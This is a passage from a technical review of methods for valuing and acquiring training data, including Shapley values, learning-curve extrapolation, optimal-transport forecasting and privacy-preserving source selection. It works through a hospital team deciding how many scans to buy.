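where S is a random sample from the population and its size is equally likely to be any number from 0 to m − 1. This is the expected marginal gain from adding z to a random dataset of random size, and z need not belong to any dataset yet. The paper proves that if swapping one example for a similar one barely changes the score, then similar examples have similar values. A seller can therefore value some examples and estimate the rest by interpolation, including examples that nobody has collected.

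The paper tests this on four datasets. A data broker estimated values for 100 or 500 examples without seeing the buyer's own 100 or 500. The buyer then calculated Data Shapley values on the pooled data. The two rankings generally agreed well, with a correlation of about 0.6 in weaker cases, and the totals were close. However, both sides calculated Shapley values, so their agreement does not show that either figure matches the buyer's marginal gain. The method also assumes that the buyer's data come from a similar population to the seller's. This may not hold for a hospital team, which often looks for outside scans because its own are not typical of the patients it wants to serve.

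Covert and colleagues tested distributional Shapley on a buyer's choice of which data to add to an existing training set. In each of 1,000 trials, they chose 20 examples from 1,000 candidates. With 100 images in the training set, distributional Shapley raised accuracy by 2.06 percentage points and random choice by 2.01. Their own method, which chooses by the predicted contribution at that size, c/100^α, raised it by 3.28. With 1,000 images in the training set, distributional Shapley raised accuracy by 0.18 points and random choice by 0.04. Results for film reviews were much the same. Covert and colleagues caution that their method considers the size of the existing dataset but not its contents, and distributional Shapley has the same limitation.

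### Selection no better than chance

Even if a developer holds every candidate and knows its exact Shapley value, these values may not be enough to tell which of two datasets would give the higher score. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that, without some restriction on the score function, no rule based on the values alone can guarantee better results than a coin toss. With n sources, a score function consists of 2ⁿ − 1 separate numbers, one for each non-empty subset, but there are only n Shapley values, so very different score functions can have identical values.

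Their example can be restated with hospitals. Suppose a test covers three diseases equally. If each of three hospitals has scans of a different disease, any two hospitals together score 2/3. Now suppose hospitals 1 and 2 both have scans of the same two diseases, and hospital 3 has scans of the third. Hospitals 1 and 2 together still score 2/3, but hospitals 1 and 3 together score 1. Each hospital's Shapley value is 1/3 in both situations.

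The theorem covers every conceivable score function, including many that no training procedure would produce, so it does not mean that Shapley selection usually fails. Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing the sources with the highest Shapley values is optimal when the score has the form V(S) = f(w₀ + Σ_{i∈S} w_i), with f increasing. Each source's weight then does not depend on what else is in the set. The scores for A, B and C cannot have this form, because B would need a larger weight than C to score higher alone, but a smaller one for A with C to score higher than A with B.

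In experiments with logistic regression, Wang and colleagues compared Shapley selection with 50,000 random subsets of each size. On clean data, Shapley selection did about as well as the average random subset, and sometimes slightly worse. When they flipped many of the labels, it came close to the best random subset or beat it. Even the poor results on clean data came from a test that favored Shapley selection, because they scored the selected data on the same validation set they had used to calculate the values.

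*Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the failures and partly repairs them by treating selection as a series of choices, each of which depends on the earlier ones. Ranking by Shapley value treats each source as adding a fixed amount, an approximation that gets worse as "curvature" rises. Each source has a ratio of its gain when added last to its gain when added first, and curvature is 1 minus the smallest of these ratios. It is 0 if returns never diminish and 1 if some source adds nothing when it comes last. For A, B and C it is 1 − 1/30, or 0.97. Chi and colleagues instead fit an approximate score function that keeps the diminishing returns, then choose examples one at a time by how much each raises that score. This did substantially better than existing methods.

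Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, keep the Shapley values but stop adding them into one total. Two training examples can have the same total while helping with different validation examples. Their method, NASH, calculates φ_i(v), the Shapley value of training example i for getting validation example v right, and looks for the set M that maximises

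Σ_v −exp( −λ Σ_{i∈M} φ_i(v) ),

where λ is a positive constant. The exponential flattens out, so more help with a case that the model probably gets right already counts for little. NASH beat both plain Shapley selection and random choice at every selection size they tried, in tasks that ranged from small tables of data to fine-tuning the language model Llama-2-7B.

Both repairs deal with redundancy among candidates that the developer can already train on, so neither helps a buyer who has not yet seen the data. *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure* (2025) goes a little further by estimating values from noisy versions of the data. Shapley selection reached a target accuracy of 69.6% with as little as 10% of the dataset, while random selection did not reach it consistently. But the estimates required several initial rounds of noisy access to every data point.

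### Dividing payment and finding errors

The Shapley value is better suited to dividing a payment among contributors, which is what Shapley designed it for. If A and B arrived together, neither has a better claim to have come first, so averaging over the orders treats them alike. Leave-one-out would pay each of them almost nothing. More generally, *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) finds that leave-one-out pays less than the Shapley value when contributors resemble each other and more when they complement each other. Jia and Pei extend the Shapley value to hospitals that supply a new random batch of 500 records for each query. They estimate the variance of each hospital's Shapley value as well as its average, so a buyer can tell a consistently useful hospital from one that happened to send a good batch.

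Shapley payments can still reward copying. With only A and C in the market, A's value would be 23 and C's 13. If A's owner also entered B under another name, the owner's total would rise to 26.3. Most of that gain would come from C's share, since the score would rise by only 1 point. Ghorbani and Zou do not propose paying people exactly their Shapley value, partly because it leaves out considerations such as privacy.

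Finding mislabelled data is the use with the strongest experimental support. A wrong label does harm in almost any subset, so the harm still shows after averaging over subsets, and the developer already has the data. The same approach can adapt cheap data to a harder task. Ghorbani and Zou collected 1,155 images of skin lesions from a web search and valued each by how much it improved a model's accuracy on images that experts had taken and labelled. Dropping the images with negative values and giving more weight to the most valuable ones raised that accuracy from 29.6% to 37.8%.

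Data can have a negative value even when its labels are correct. When Ghorbani and Zou valued 22 British health centres as sources of data for predicting colon cancer, Nottingham had a clearly negative value. In the data as a whole, patients who developed the disease tended to be older than those who did not, but in Nottingham the two groups did not differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that Nottingham's patients differed from those elsewhere, in which case a developer building a model for Nottingham might want more of its data.

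## Learning curves and the worth of more data of the same kind

Developers who want more data of the kind they already have can estimate its worth without valuing individual examples, by measuring how much their model improved as the dataset grew and extrapolating the trend. A learning curve plots the model's score or error against the number of training examples. If error(n) is the error after training on n examples, the marginal gain from m more examples of the same kind is error(n) − error(n + m).

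### Fitting a curve and extending it

The hospital team has 10,000 labelled scans and wants to cut its error from 13.2% to 10%. It could proceed as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of growing size from the 10,000 scans, with each subset containing the previous one.
2. Train the same kind of model on each subset and measure its error on the same validation set.
3. Choose a formula with a few unknown constants and find the values that bring it closest to the measured errors.
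4. Extend the curve past 10,000 scans to find the error at a larger size, or the size at which the error reaches 10%.

The usual formula is a power law with a floor:

error(n) = a·n^(−b) + c.

The floor c is the error that would remain with unlimited data of this kind, perhaps because some scans are ambiguous. The rest, a·n^(−b), is the error that more data can remove. Each doubling of n multiplies it by 2^(−b).

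Suppose the team measures errors of 20% with 2,500 scans, 16% with 5,000 and 13.2% with 10,000. The first doubling cut the error by 4 points and the second by 2.8. Since c is the same in every measurement, it drops out of these differences, and 2^(−b) = 2.8/4 = 0.7. Each further doubling should therefore cut the error by 0.7 times as much as the one before. Going to 20,000 scans would cut it by 1.96 points, to 11.2%. All future doublings together would cut it by 1.96/(1 − 0.7) = 6.5 points, so the floor is 6.7%. To reach 10%, the team has to shrink the removable part of the error from 6.5 points to 3.3. That takes 1.89 doublings, or about 37,000 scans in total, so the team would have to label 27,000 more.

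The curve also gives the worth of smaller purchases. The next 1,000 scans would cut the error by 0.31 points, but once the team had 37,000 scans, another 1,000 would cut it by only 0.05 points.

Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, use the same subtraction to remove the floor when they forecast the performance of large language models from small ones. Although real curves often bend away from a single power law, they advise against adding more terms to the formula when the pilot runs cover a narrow range of sizes. Over such a range the terms look almost alike, so small measurement errors lead to large extrapolation errors.

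### What one misread scan can do

Even the three-constant formula is very sensitive to its last point:

| Error at 10,000 scans | Implied floor | Scans needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 13.0% | 4.0% | 27,000 |
| 13.2% | 6.7% | 37,000 |
| 13.4% | 8.6% | 71,000 |
| 13.6% | 10.0% | No amount is enough |

With 500 validation scans, an error of 13.2% means 66 mistakes. One more mistake would nearly double the estimate, and two more would imply that the team can never reach its target with data of this kind. A larger validation set would help, as would averaging the errors of several models trained at each size on different random subsets.

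Three measurements also cannot test the formula, because a formula with three constants will pass through them exactly. The team could add a subset of 1,250 scans, where the curve implies an error of 25.7%. If the measured error were 23%, the team should distrust the estimate of 37,000. Fitting the curve to the smaller subsets and predicting the error for the largest is more informative, because it tests extrapolation to larger datasets. *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026), which estimates how much data classifiers of motion-sensor readings need, does this repeatedly, fitting the curve to the first two points, then the first three, and so on up to ten, to find out how many points the curve needs to be reliable.

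A curve that passes this test can still predict poorly further from the pilot runs. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent b widens a forecast's range in proportion to the forecast's logarithmic distance from those runs, and that estimating the floor adds more uncertainty.

### Simulated purchases on seven vision tasks

In 2012, Figueroa and colleagues were already fitting learning curves to predict how many examples a classifier would need. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, tested how well such curves guide purchases of data. They compared the power law with three rivals. All four formulas describe a score from 0 to 100, and the θs are constants to fit:

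| Curve | Score with n examples | Among the two most pessimistic, out of 21 fits |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | θ₁·n^θ₂ + θ₃ | 0 |
| Logarithmic | θ₁·log(n + θ₂) + θ₃ | 7 |
| Algebraic root | 100n / (1 + abs(θ₁n)^θ₂)^(1/θ₂) + θ₃ | 13 |
| Arctan | (200/π)·arctan(θ₁·(π/2)·n + θ₂) + θ₃ | 19 |

A pessimistic curve predicts low scores and therefore leads to large data purchases. The arctan and algebraic root curves level off as n grows, while the logarithmic curve rises without limit. If the fitted θ₂ is negative, the power law levels off at θ₃, a ceiling that corresponds to the floor c. If θ₂ is positive, the power law also rises without limit.

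The seven tasks covered image classification, object detection and segmentation (labelling every pixel). For each task, Mahmood and colleagues imagined a buyer who held 10% of the full dataset (20% in one case) and wanted to reach a target score. The buyer fitted a curve to the scores from at most ten subsets, bought the amount of data it implied was needed, added the new score to the curve and tried again, with a limit of one, three or five rounds. To save computation, they interpolated each new score from scores already measured at a few dataset sizes instead of retraining a model after each purchase, so a real buyer would probably face more noise.

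A good forecast of the score can still give a poor estimate of the data needed. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, reaching 67% accuracy took about 900,000 images. Curves fitted to the first 600,000 images predicted the accuracy at 900,000 to within 1 to 6 points, but their estimates of the number of images needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000. The curve is nearly flat at that size, so a small error in accuracy becomes a large error in the number of images. The hospital team has the same problem. If its fitted curve were one point too optimistic throughout, the team would need 74,000 scans instead of 37,000.

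The curve that fitted best led to the worst estimate of how much data to buy. When the buyer started with 10% of ImageNet, the arctan curve had a typical error of 3.2 points on larger datasets, compared with 17 for the logarithmic curve, 24 for the power law and 60 for the algebraic root. But for the 67% target, it implied a first purchase of about 4.5 million images, five times as many as needed, while the other curves implied roughly the right amount. This is probably because an arctan curve levels off early. If it levels off close to the target, a slight error in its height can shift the point where it reaches the target by millions of images. A buyer should therefore judge a formula by the purchases it would have led to on earlier tasks, as well as by its fit.

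With only one round, a buyer who relied on the power law, logarithmic or algebraic root curve bought too little data on every task except one. More rounds helped because each purchase added a measurement closer to the target. Mahmood and colleagues also added a correction factor, which makes the buyer aim for a score slightly above the real target. They set the correction by simulating purchases on an older task, CIFAR10, and choosing the smallest value that would have met every target there. For the hospital team, a correction of half a point would mean aiming for an error of 9.5%, and so for 51,000 scans.

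The next table gives the results for the power law on five of the tasks. Each figure is the amount of data the buyer ended up with divided by the minimum needed, for the target where that ratio was lowest. A figure below 1 means the buyer missed at least one target.

| Task | One round | Five rounds | One round, corrected | Five rounds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 classification | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.03 |
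| ImageNet classification | 0.43 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| VOC object detection | 1.08 | 1.10 | 6.42 | 2.03 |
| BDD100K segmentation | 0.49 | 0.94 | 2.45 | 1.48 |
| nuScenes segmentation | 0.58 | 0.94 | 24.58 | 1.07 |

With five rounds and a correction, the three optimistic curves usually led to a total between one and two times the minimum, and 2.5 times at worst. The correction was much less safe with a single round. On nuScenes, a set of driving scenes, it raised the purchase from about half the necessary data to at least 25 times the necessary amount. A correction learned on small photographs of animals and vehicles evidently does not suit every task, and a buyer with only one round cannot detect the mismatch in time to adjust.

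For that buyer, Mahmood and colleagues suggest fitting eight different curves and using the smallest and largest estimates of the data needed as bounds. In image classification, the amount actually needed fell within the bounds more than 80% of the time. But the bounds were often too wide to set a budget. For one detection task, they ranged from 0.56 to 31 times the amount needed.

Later work kept the general approach. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (2023) replaced the single power law with a piecewise one, which can change form as the dataset grows, and in most cases more accurately estimated how much data was needed. *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2022) used the single power law to plan a collection budget.

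### Later tests of the curves

All these formulas assume that more data always helps and that returns diminish. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested this in *LCDB 1.1* on up to 265 datasets, mostly tables, with 28 standard learning methods. In about 14% of the curves, the error rose at some point as the data grew or the returns failed to diminish, by a statistically significant margin. The share was 1.5% for decision trees, 5.3% for logistic regression, 28% for a simple neural network and 58% for one type of support vector machine. Putting the input features on a common scale largely fixed the problem for the neural network but for few of the other methods. A power law's typical squared error was more than ten times as large on the curves that violated the assumptions as on the rest, even at the points used to fit it. Yan and colleagues used default training settings, so a developer who tunes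 them may see fewer such curves.

Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, studied a problem close to the hospital team's. They trained classifiers for 21 findings on chest X-rays and fitted a power law with a ceiling to the AUC reached with at most 50 positive cases and five normal images per positive case. The average forecast error fell quickly until the fits included 50 to 100 positive cases, and they conclude that a pilot of this size is reliable.

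Their individual results are less reassuring. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, one model's curve implied an AUC of 0.90 with 67 positive cases, but the model reached only 0.81 with all the available training data. Unless that data included fewer than 67 cases of this common finding, the curve was much too optimistic. Many other curves implied a need for more than a million cases, but a buyer can learn little from that except that the fitted curve was nearly flat. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), a review of methods, likewise describes the accuracy of extrapolation as variable, and adds that researchers got better results when they supplemented a small sample with similar outside data.

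Part of the problem may be the training runs rather than the formula. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to forecast the loss of larger ones (loss measures how badly a model predicts text). They found no curve when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, but with 256 combinations the forecast was accurate. Good settings were rarer for small models trained on little data, so careless tuning distorts the start of the curve most. If poor settings accounted for half a percentage point of the hospital team's 20% error at 2,500 scans, the corrected curve would imply that the team needs 28,000 scans instead of 37,000.

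Tuning did not make long extrapolations reliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted independent curves, each to 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it because their estimates of the floor varied widely. These experiments increased model size and data together, but the hospital team's estimate depends on the floor in the same way. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines how different laws can fit the same runs almost equally well, but does not settle which run sizes would make an extrapolation trustworthy.

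### Tasks for language models

The loss of a language model usually follows a smooth curve, but buyers care more about whether the model can answer questions or write working code. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 such tasks from an earlier study. As the loss fell, performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others it was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or got worse over part or all of the range. Results on the same task could also differ between studies. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one set of models but followed a clean curve in another, where the questions had more answer choices.

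Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better results by predicting accuracy directly from the amount of computation used in training. They fitted −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy (adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests), C is the computation, and A and α are constants for each task. On 12 benchmarks, with up to 6.7 times the computation of the largest run in the fit, the average error was 2.0 points. It was largest, at 5.6 points, for mathematical word problems. For a buyer of data, their second formula is more useful:

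−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the size of the model and D the amount of training data. If the model's size stays fixed, A/N^α acts as a floor, and the buyer can reduce only B/D^β. This formula had an average error of 1.8 points on runs outside the fit.

These results are compatible with the figure of 39%, because Krajewski and colleagues used popular benchmarks and a consistent training method, and left runs that scored less than 5 points above chance out of the direct fit. A buyer whose pilot models still score near chance has no curve to fit. Where small models already improve steadily, forecasting over less than a tenfold increase seems reasonable. Outside those conditions, the buyer should first confirm that the task has a predictable curve.

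Using a curve fitted to someone else's models is riskier. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that the error of fitted logistic curves was about four times as large on model families left out of the fits as on new runs of models the fits had included. They then trained a neural network on the records of earlier training runs to make the forecasts. After seeing the first 20% of a run, it predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the logistic curves, even though the curves were given the model's future loss. The network also gave ranges meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time, and they contained it 77.6% of the time. A range like that makes it easier for a buyer to decide how much to spend than a single number does.

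Sometimes a developer has too few labelled examples to draw a learning curve. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, estimate the curve from 32 examples. They choose examples on which the model is unsure and compute the direction in which training on each one would change the model. If the directions agree, what the model learns from one example should help with the others, so the model should need fewer examples. They convert the median agreement into a full curve using 29 other tasks whose curves they had already measured.

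On 30 tasks, they compared this method with two simpler policies for reaching 90% of human-level performance. Labelling 5,000 examples at once wasted an average of 2,602 labels. Labelling in small steps wasted none but took five extra training runs. Their method wasted 701 labels and took one extra run. It did worse on two broad exams, where the model stayed below about 75% of human performance even after 10,000 examples. The method assumes that the model will reach human level within 5,000 examples, so it cannot detect when performance will level off below the target.

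### The same source and the same model

Every forecast of this kind assumes that the next examples will come from the same distribution as the current ones and that the model and training method will stay fixed. Mahmood and colleagues state both assumptions and acknowledge that developers often break them, for instance by changing the model between rounds or looking for more examples of a class the model gets wrong.

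Changing the model can matter more than buying more data. Nechaev and colleagues estimated from learning curves that detecting pulmonary fibrosis with an AUC of 0.90 would take 2,545 positive cases for a model pretrained on everyday photographs, but only 8 for the best model pretrained on chest X-rays. Although these estimates are rough, the hospital team should try other pretrained models on its existing 10,000 scans before paying radiologists to label another 27,000.

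The distribution can change even within one hospital. Random subsets of the existing scans all contain the same mix of years, scanners and patients, so the fitted curve won't reflect the change if next year's scans come from a new machine. The team can look for such changes by training on its older scans and testing on the most recent ones. It has no curve for another hospital's archive.

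## Judging a new source from a sample or a protected test

Before paying, the hospital team can learn something about the other hospital's archive if the seller provides a pilot sample or allows a test on scans the team never sees. With a pilot sample, the team has to guess from a few hundred scans how useful tens of thousands would be. A protected test can cover the whole archive, but it usually yields a single number, and the team has to trust whoever runs it.

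### Optimal transport distance

An archive is more likely to help if its scans resemble the ones the model will have to read. Optimal transport distance is a way of measuring this resemblance. If each dataset were a pile of earth, the distance would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting work as the amount of earth times how far it travels. For n training examples x_i and m validation examples y_j,

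OT = min_π Σ_i Σ_j π_ij c(x_i, y_j),

where c(x_i, y_j) is the cost of turning x_i into y_j, and π_ij is the share of the weight that moves from one to the other. Each training example has a weight of 1/n to give away, and each validation example has to receive 1/m. The cost can include a penalty for a different label as well as for a different image, so wrong labels tend to increase the distance.

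Suppose only a patient's age matters, and half the patients in the validation set are 40 and half are 60. A source in which everyone is 40 has a distance of 10 from the validation set, since half its weight has to move 20 years. A source in which everyone is 70 has a distance of 20. But an equal mixture of the two has a distance of only 5, because the 40-year-olds stay where they are and the 70-year-olds each move 10 years. So the second source is worth adding to the first, even though it looks worse on its own.

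### Projektor

Kang, Sahu and colleagues (2023), in *Performance Scaling via Optimal Transport*, use this distance to predict the score of a model trained on data that the buyer has mostly not seen. Their method, Projektor, works as follows:

1. The buyer chooses two small dataset sizes, N₀ and N₁, that the pilot samples can supply.
2. At each size, the buyer mixes the pilot samples in various proportions. For each mixture, the buyer measures the distance to the validation set, trains a model and records its score.
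3. At each size, the buyer fits a straight line, score = a₁ × OT + a₀. If the score is accuracy, a₁ should be negative.
4. For any mixture under consideration, the buyer reads off the predicted scores at N₀ and N₁ and extends them to the size of the purchase.

The straight line has a basis in theory. If a model's output never changes too sharply with its input, the distance between two datasets limits how differently the model can perform on them. Nobody knows how sharply a large neural network's output can change, so Kang and colleagues estimate the slope from the small training runs. They also propose a version in which the slope and intercept depend on each source's share of the mixture.

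The last step assumes that the score rises by the same amount each time the data double, but lets that amount differ from one mixture to another:

V(N) = [ log(N/N₀) × V(N₁) − log(N/N₁) × V(N₀) ] / log(N₁/N₀).

Suppose a mixture scores 70% with 5,000 examples and 74% with 10,000. If each doubling keeps adding 4 points, the forecast for 40,000 examples, two doublings later, is 74 + 2 × 4 = 82%. A rival mixture that scores 71% and 74.5% is better at both sizes, but it gains only 3.5 points per doubling, so its forecast is 81.5%. A buyer who picked the mixture with the better pilot scores would choose the one with the lower forecast.

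Accuracy can't keep rising by a constant amount with every doubling. The same formula predicts an accuracy of 102% seven doublings past 10,000, and it can overestimate accuracy well before that. The hospital team's own scans gave accuracies of 80% with 2,500 and 84% with 5,000, so the formula predicts 88% with 10,000, but the team measured 86.8%.

Forecasting far beyond the size of the pilot sample also magnifies small errors. Kang and colleagues set N₁ to the size of the smallest pilot sample and N₀ to two-thirds of it. With a pilot sample of 200 scans and a purchase of 50,000, the formula multiplies the score at 200 by 14.6 and subtracts 13.6 times the score at 133. An error of one percentage point in the score at 200 therefore becomes an error of almost 15 points in the forecast.

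Kang and colleagues first tested how well the fitted lines predict unfamiliar mixtures. They fitted each method on mixtures in which one source made up less than 55% of the data, then predicted accuracy for mixtures where it made up more. The four rival formulas used only the proportions and ignored the distance. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Task | Projektor, straight line | Projektor, richer version | Best of four rivals |
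|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4.26 | 7.27 | 7.27 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.95 | 1.26 | 2.90 |
| ImageNet-100 photographs | 1.03 | 0.38 | 2.27 |
| Film reviews | 1.87 | 1.16 | 2.74 |

The distance helped on every task, but on the digits it helped only the straight line, and the richer version did no better than two of the rivals. The straight line needed about 15 training runs and the richer version about 25. When Kang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among the sources in four other ways, the straight line had an average error of 7.07 points in one case, so fitting only two parameters is not always safe for a buyer.

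Forecasts for larger datasets were also fairly accurate. Using 1,000 examples, some of them mislabeled, the richer version predicted accuracy at sizes up to 10,000 with an average error below 2 points. In the selection test, a buyer could acquire 50,000 ImageNet-100 images from three sources after seeing 10,000 from each. Projektor's mixture led to about 3% better performance than the mixtures chosen by rival methods, which included leave-one-out and Shapley values.

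In most of these tests, the researchers created the sources by dividing one benchmark into groups of classes. The sources therefore differed in what the data showed but hardly at all in how it was recorded, whereas scans from two hospitals differ in both. The purchases were also only five to ten times the size of the pilot samples. A pilot in that proportion could require examining 10,000 scans, which few sellers would allow free of charge.

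### Choosing from five examples and some statistics

Real sellers reveal much less. Chen, Acun and colleagues (2023), in *Data Acquisition*, looked at 14 marketplaces and suppliers. Six showed buyers a few samples, six offered only a description or other metadata, and nine kept their prices hidden. Gradient Health, which sells medical images from various hospitals, offered only metadata.

Chen and colleagues then built a challenge around these conditions for DataPerf, a set of benchmarks about data instead of models. Each of five simulated markets has 20 providers selling text labelled by sentiment, such as positive or negative. The text comes in the form of 768 numerical features. For each provider, the buyer sees five examples, the price, the distribution of each feature and of the label, and the correlation between each feature and the label. A complete dataset costs $100, part of one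 costs proportionally less, and the buyer has $150. The buyer also holds a small labelled dataset for evaluation. The score is

100 × [ 0.98 × accuracy + 0.02 × (share of the budget left unspent) ].

The simplest strategies were to buy one provider's whole dataset or to spend the same amount on all 20. Others compared the providers' correlations with the buyer's own data. One strategy dropped the least similar providers and divided the money among the rest. Another trained a model on the buyer's data and favoured providers whose correlations agreed with the model's weights, spending $100 on the best match and $50 on the next. None of the strategies used the five examples. The averages below are over all five markets:

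| Strategy | Average score | Lowest score in any market |
|---|---|---|
| One provider, chosen at random | 71.2 | 32.4 |
| All 20 providers equally | 74.0 | 73.4 |
| Without the least similar 20% | 75.0 | 74.4 |
| Without the least similar 80% | 73.4 | 71.1 |
| Best two matches on five important features | 75.3 | 72.5 |
| Best two matches on all features | 75.6 | 73.5 |
| Best two by smallest distance between weights and correlations | 69.8 | 47.4 |
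| Best single provider, known only afterwards | 77.9 | 77.6 |

The statistics were useful for identifying bad providers. In the first market, the three providers whose correlations were least like the buyer's were the three worst purchases, with scores of around 50. Dropping the least similar fifth of providers beat buying from everyone in all five markets. The statistics were much less useful for ranking the rest, and dropping four-fifths of providers did worse on average than dropping none. Buying only from the best provider beat every strategy based on statistics in every market, although two-thirds of a point of its score came from leaving $50 unspent.

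Small changes in the calculation could lead to very poor purchases. In the first market, the strategy based on distance spent most of its money on one of the three bad providers, although the other two matching methods had identified it as bad. Chen and colleagues conclude that no strategy is best everywhere. In the journal version, Chen, Acun and colleagues (2025), everyone named as submitting a strategy is a co-author, so this was a small contest.

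For the hospital team, the results suggest asking every seller for the correlation between image features and diagnoses, and using the answers to rule sellers out. No scans need to change hands, but the team would have to trust the sellers' figures.

### Measures that need no task or labels

A seller and buyer may not agree on a validation set, or the buyer may not yet know what the data are for. Amiri, Berdoz and Raskar, in *Fundamentals of Task-Agnostic Data Valuation*, therefore compare two datasets without a model, a test or labels. The buyer finds the principal components of its data, which are the directions in which the data vary most, and sends them to the seller. The seller reports how much its own data vary in each direction. If λ_i is the buyer's variance in direction i, μ_i is the seller's, and there are d directions, then

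diversity = ( Π_i |λ_i − μ_i| / max(λ_i, μ_i) )^(1/d)

relevance = ( Π_i min(λ_i, μ_i) / max(λ_i, μ_i) )^(1/d).

Diversity and relevance each lie between 0 and 1, and they never add up to more than 1. If the buyer's variances are 4 and 1 and the seller's are 2 and 2, diversity and relevance are both 0.5. Amiri and colleagues suggest this balance as a safe default, since the data would be familiar enough to be useful and different enough to add something.

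In the experiments, the buyer had images of the digits 0 to 4. Sellers with fewer of those digits scored higher on diversity and lower on relevance. Pictures of sandals and coats scored higher still on diversity and lower still on relevance, and random noise had the highest diversity and lowest relevance. A buyer who looked only for diversity would therefore have bought the noise, which is useless.

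Relevance detected the noise in that experiment because the noise's variances differed from the buyer's, but it would not always do so. The two measures use only the variances and covariances of the seller's data, so a seller could replace every record with random numbers that have the same covariances and get the same result. In the example above, random numbers with variances of 2 and 2 would achieve the recommended balance without describing any patient. Shuffling the labels would not change the result either, because the formulas don't use them.

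Another weakness of the diversity formula is that a perfect match in one direction makes the total zero, because the formula multiplies the values for each direction together. A seller with variances of 4 and 100 would have zero diversity for this buyer, even though its variance in the second direction is 100 times the buyer's.

*Private, Augmentation-Robust and Task-Agnostic Data Valuation Approach for Data Marketplace* (2024) introduces PriArTa, which also measures the distance between the buyer's and seller's distributions. It is designed so that common transformations, such as altered copies of the same images, do not count as new data. That helps with redundancy, but a buyer cannot tell from a distance between distributions whether the new examples would improve a particular model. Amiri and colleagues also did not train any models to test whether their measures predict a marginal gain.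 The hospital team has a task and a validation set, so it has little reason to use a measure that ignores both, except as a quick check for overlap.

### A marketplace sandbox

The most direct protected test is to let a marketplace train the buyer's model on the seller's data and report the score. Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris propose this in *Try Before You Buy*. The marketplace tests each dataset separately, so ten archives require ten tests instead of the 1,024 needed to try every combination. In experiments with synthetic and real data, buyers who knew only these individual scores chose nearly as well as buyers who knew the score of every combination.

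Individual scores can still mislead a buyer when archives overlap, because two near-duplicates may both score well alone, but the second adds little once the buyer has the first. The buyer can avoid this by retesting the remaining archives after each purchase, with the purchased data included. For ten archives, that takes at most 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 tests.

The buyer learns the scores without having to reveal anything about its model to the seller. However, the marketplace has to hold the seller's complete dataset and the buyer's code and validation set, unless it uses special hardware or encryption to keep them from its own staff. Chen and colleagues object that sellers in real markets do not give this kind of access. Each test also requires a full training run, which takes a modest amount of computing for a classifier of scans but could be prohibitive for a large language model.

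### Choosing a partner hospital under encryption

*Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination* (Fuentes, Xu and Chen, 2025) removes the need for a trusted marketplace. Its method, SecureKL, uses secure multi-party computation, in which two parties calculate a result together from encrypted inputs and neither sees the other's. The buyer, a hospital, and a hospital that might supply data train a simple model to guess which of them each patient record came from. The score is the model's average output over the buyer's patients. If the model can't distinguish the two hospitals, the score is 0.5 or lower, and the buyer prefers the hospital with the lowest score. Both hospitals have to cooperate to decrypt the score, and neither learns anything else except the size and format of the other's data.

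Fuentes and colleagues tried this on 12 American hospitals, each of which wanted to predict deaths in intensive care. Every hospital started with 1,500 patient records and added 1,500 from each partner. With one partner, 10 of the 12 models improved, and with two or three partners all of them did, so 34 of the 36 combinations were successful. The table compares ways of choosing three partners:

| Basis for choosing | Median rise in AUC | Did every hospital improve? |
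|---|---|---|
| SecureKL, with all records encrypted | 0.020 | Yes |
| The same score from 10% of records, unencrypted | 0.018 | Yes |
| The same score from 1% of records, unencrypted | 0.017 | No |
| Similar ages | 0.014 | No |
| Similar balance of men and women | 0.012 | No |
| Similar racial mix | 0.008 | No |

The success rate of 34 out of 36 overstates how well the score works. Three partners give a hospital four times as much data, which would often help even if they were badly chosen. A stricter test is whether lower scores go with larger gains across all pairs of hospitals. That correlation was only −0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in gain. For one hospital, the score predicted gains so poorly that Fuentes and colleagues suggest choosing partners at random.

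The encrypted and unencrypted scores ranked hospitals similarly, with an average correlation of 0.91, and predicted the gain almost equally badly. But the encryption library did not support a better training algorithm, which strengthened the scores' correlation with the gain from 0.18 to 0.28. With either algorithm, scores from samples of 300 records or fewer had no statistically significant relation to the gain. This favours a protected test over a pilot sample, since only the protected test can use every record without exposing them, though choosing partners with it rather than with a sample raised median AUC by just 0.002.

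A deeper limitation is that SecureKL scores a source only on its similarity to the buyer's data, so a copy of the buyer's own records would get an excellent score. The hospital team might do better with an archive that resembles its future patients than with one that resembles its past patients, and these archives can differ if the team's 10,000 scans lack certain conditions. Each hospital would also need technical staff to run and maintain the system, and encrypted training hides the usual signs that something has gone wrong.

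### SecDVA

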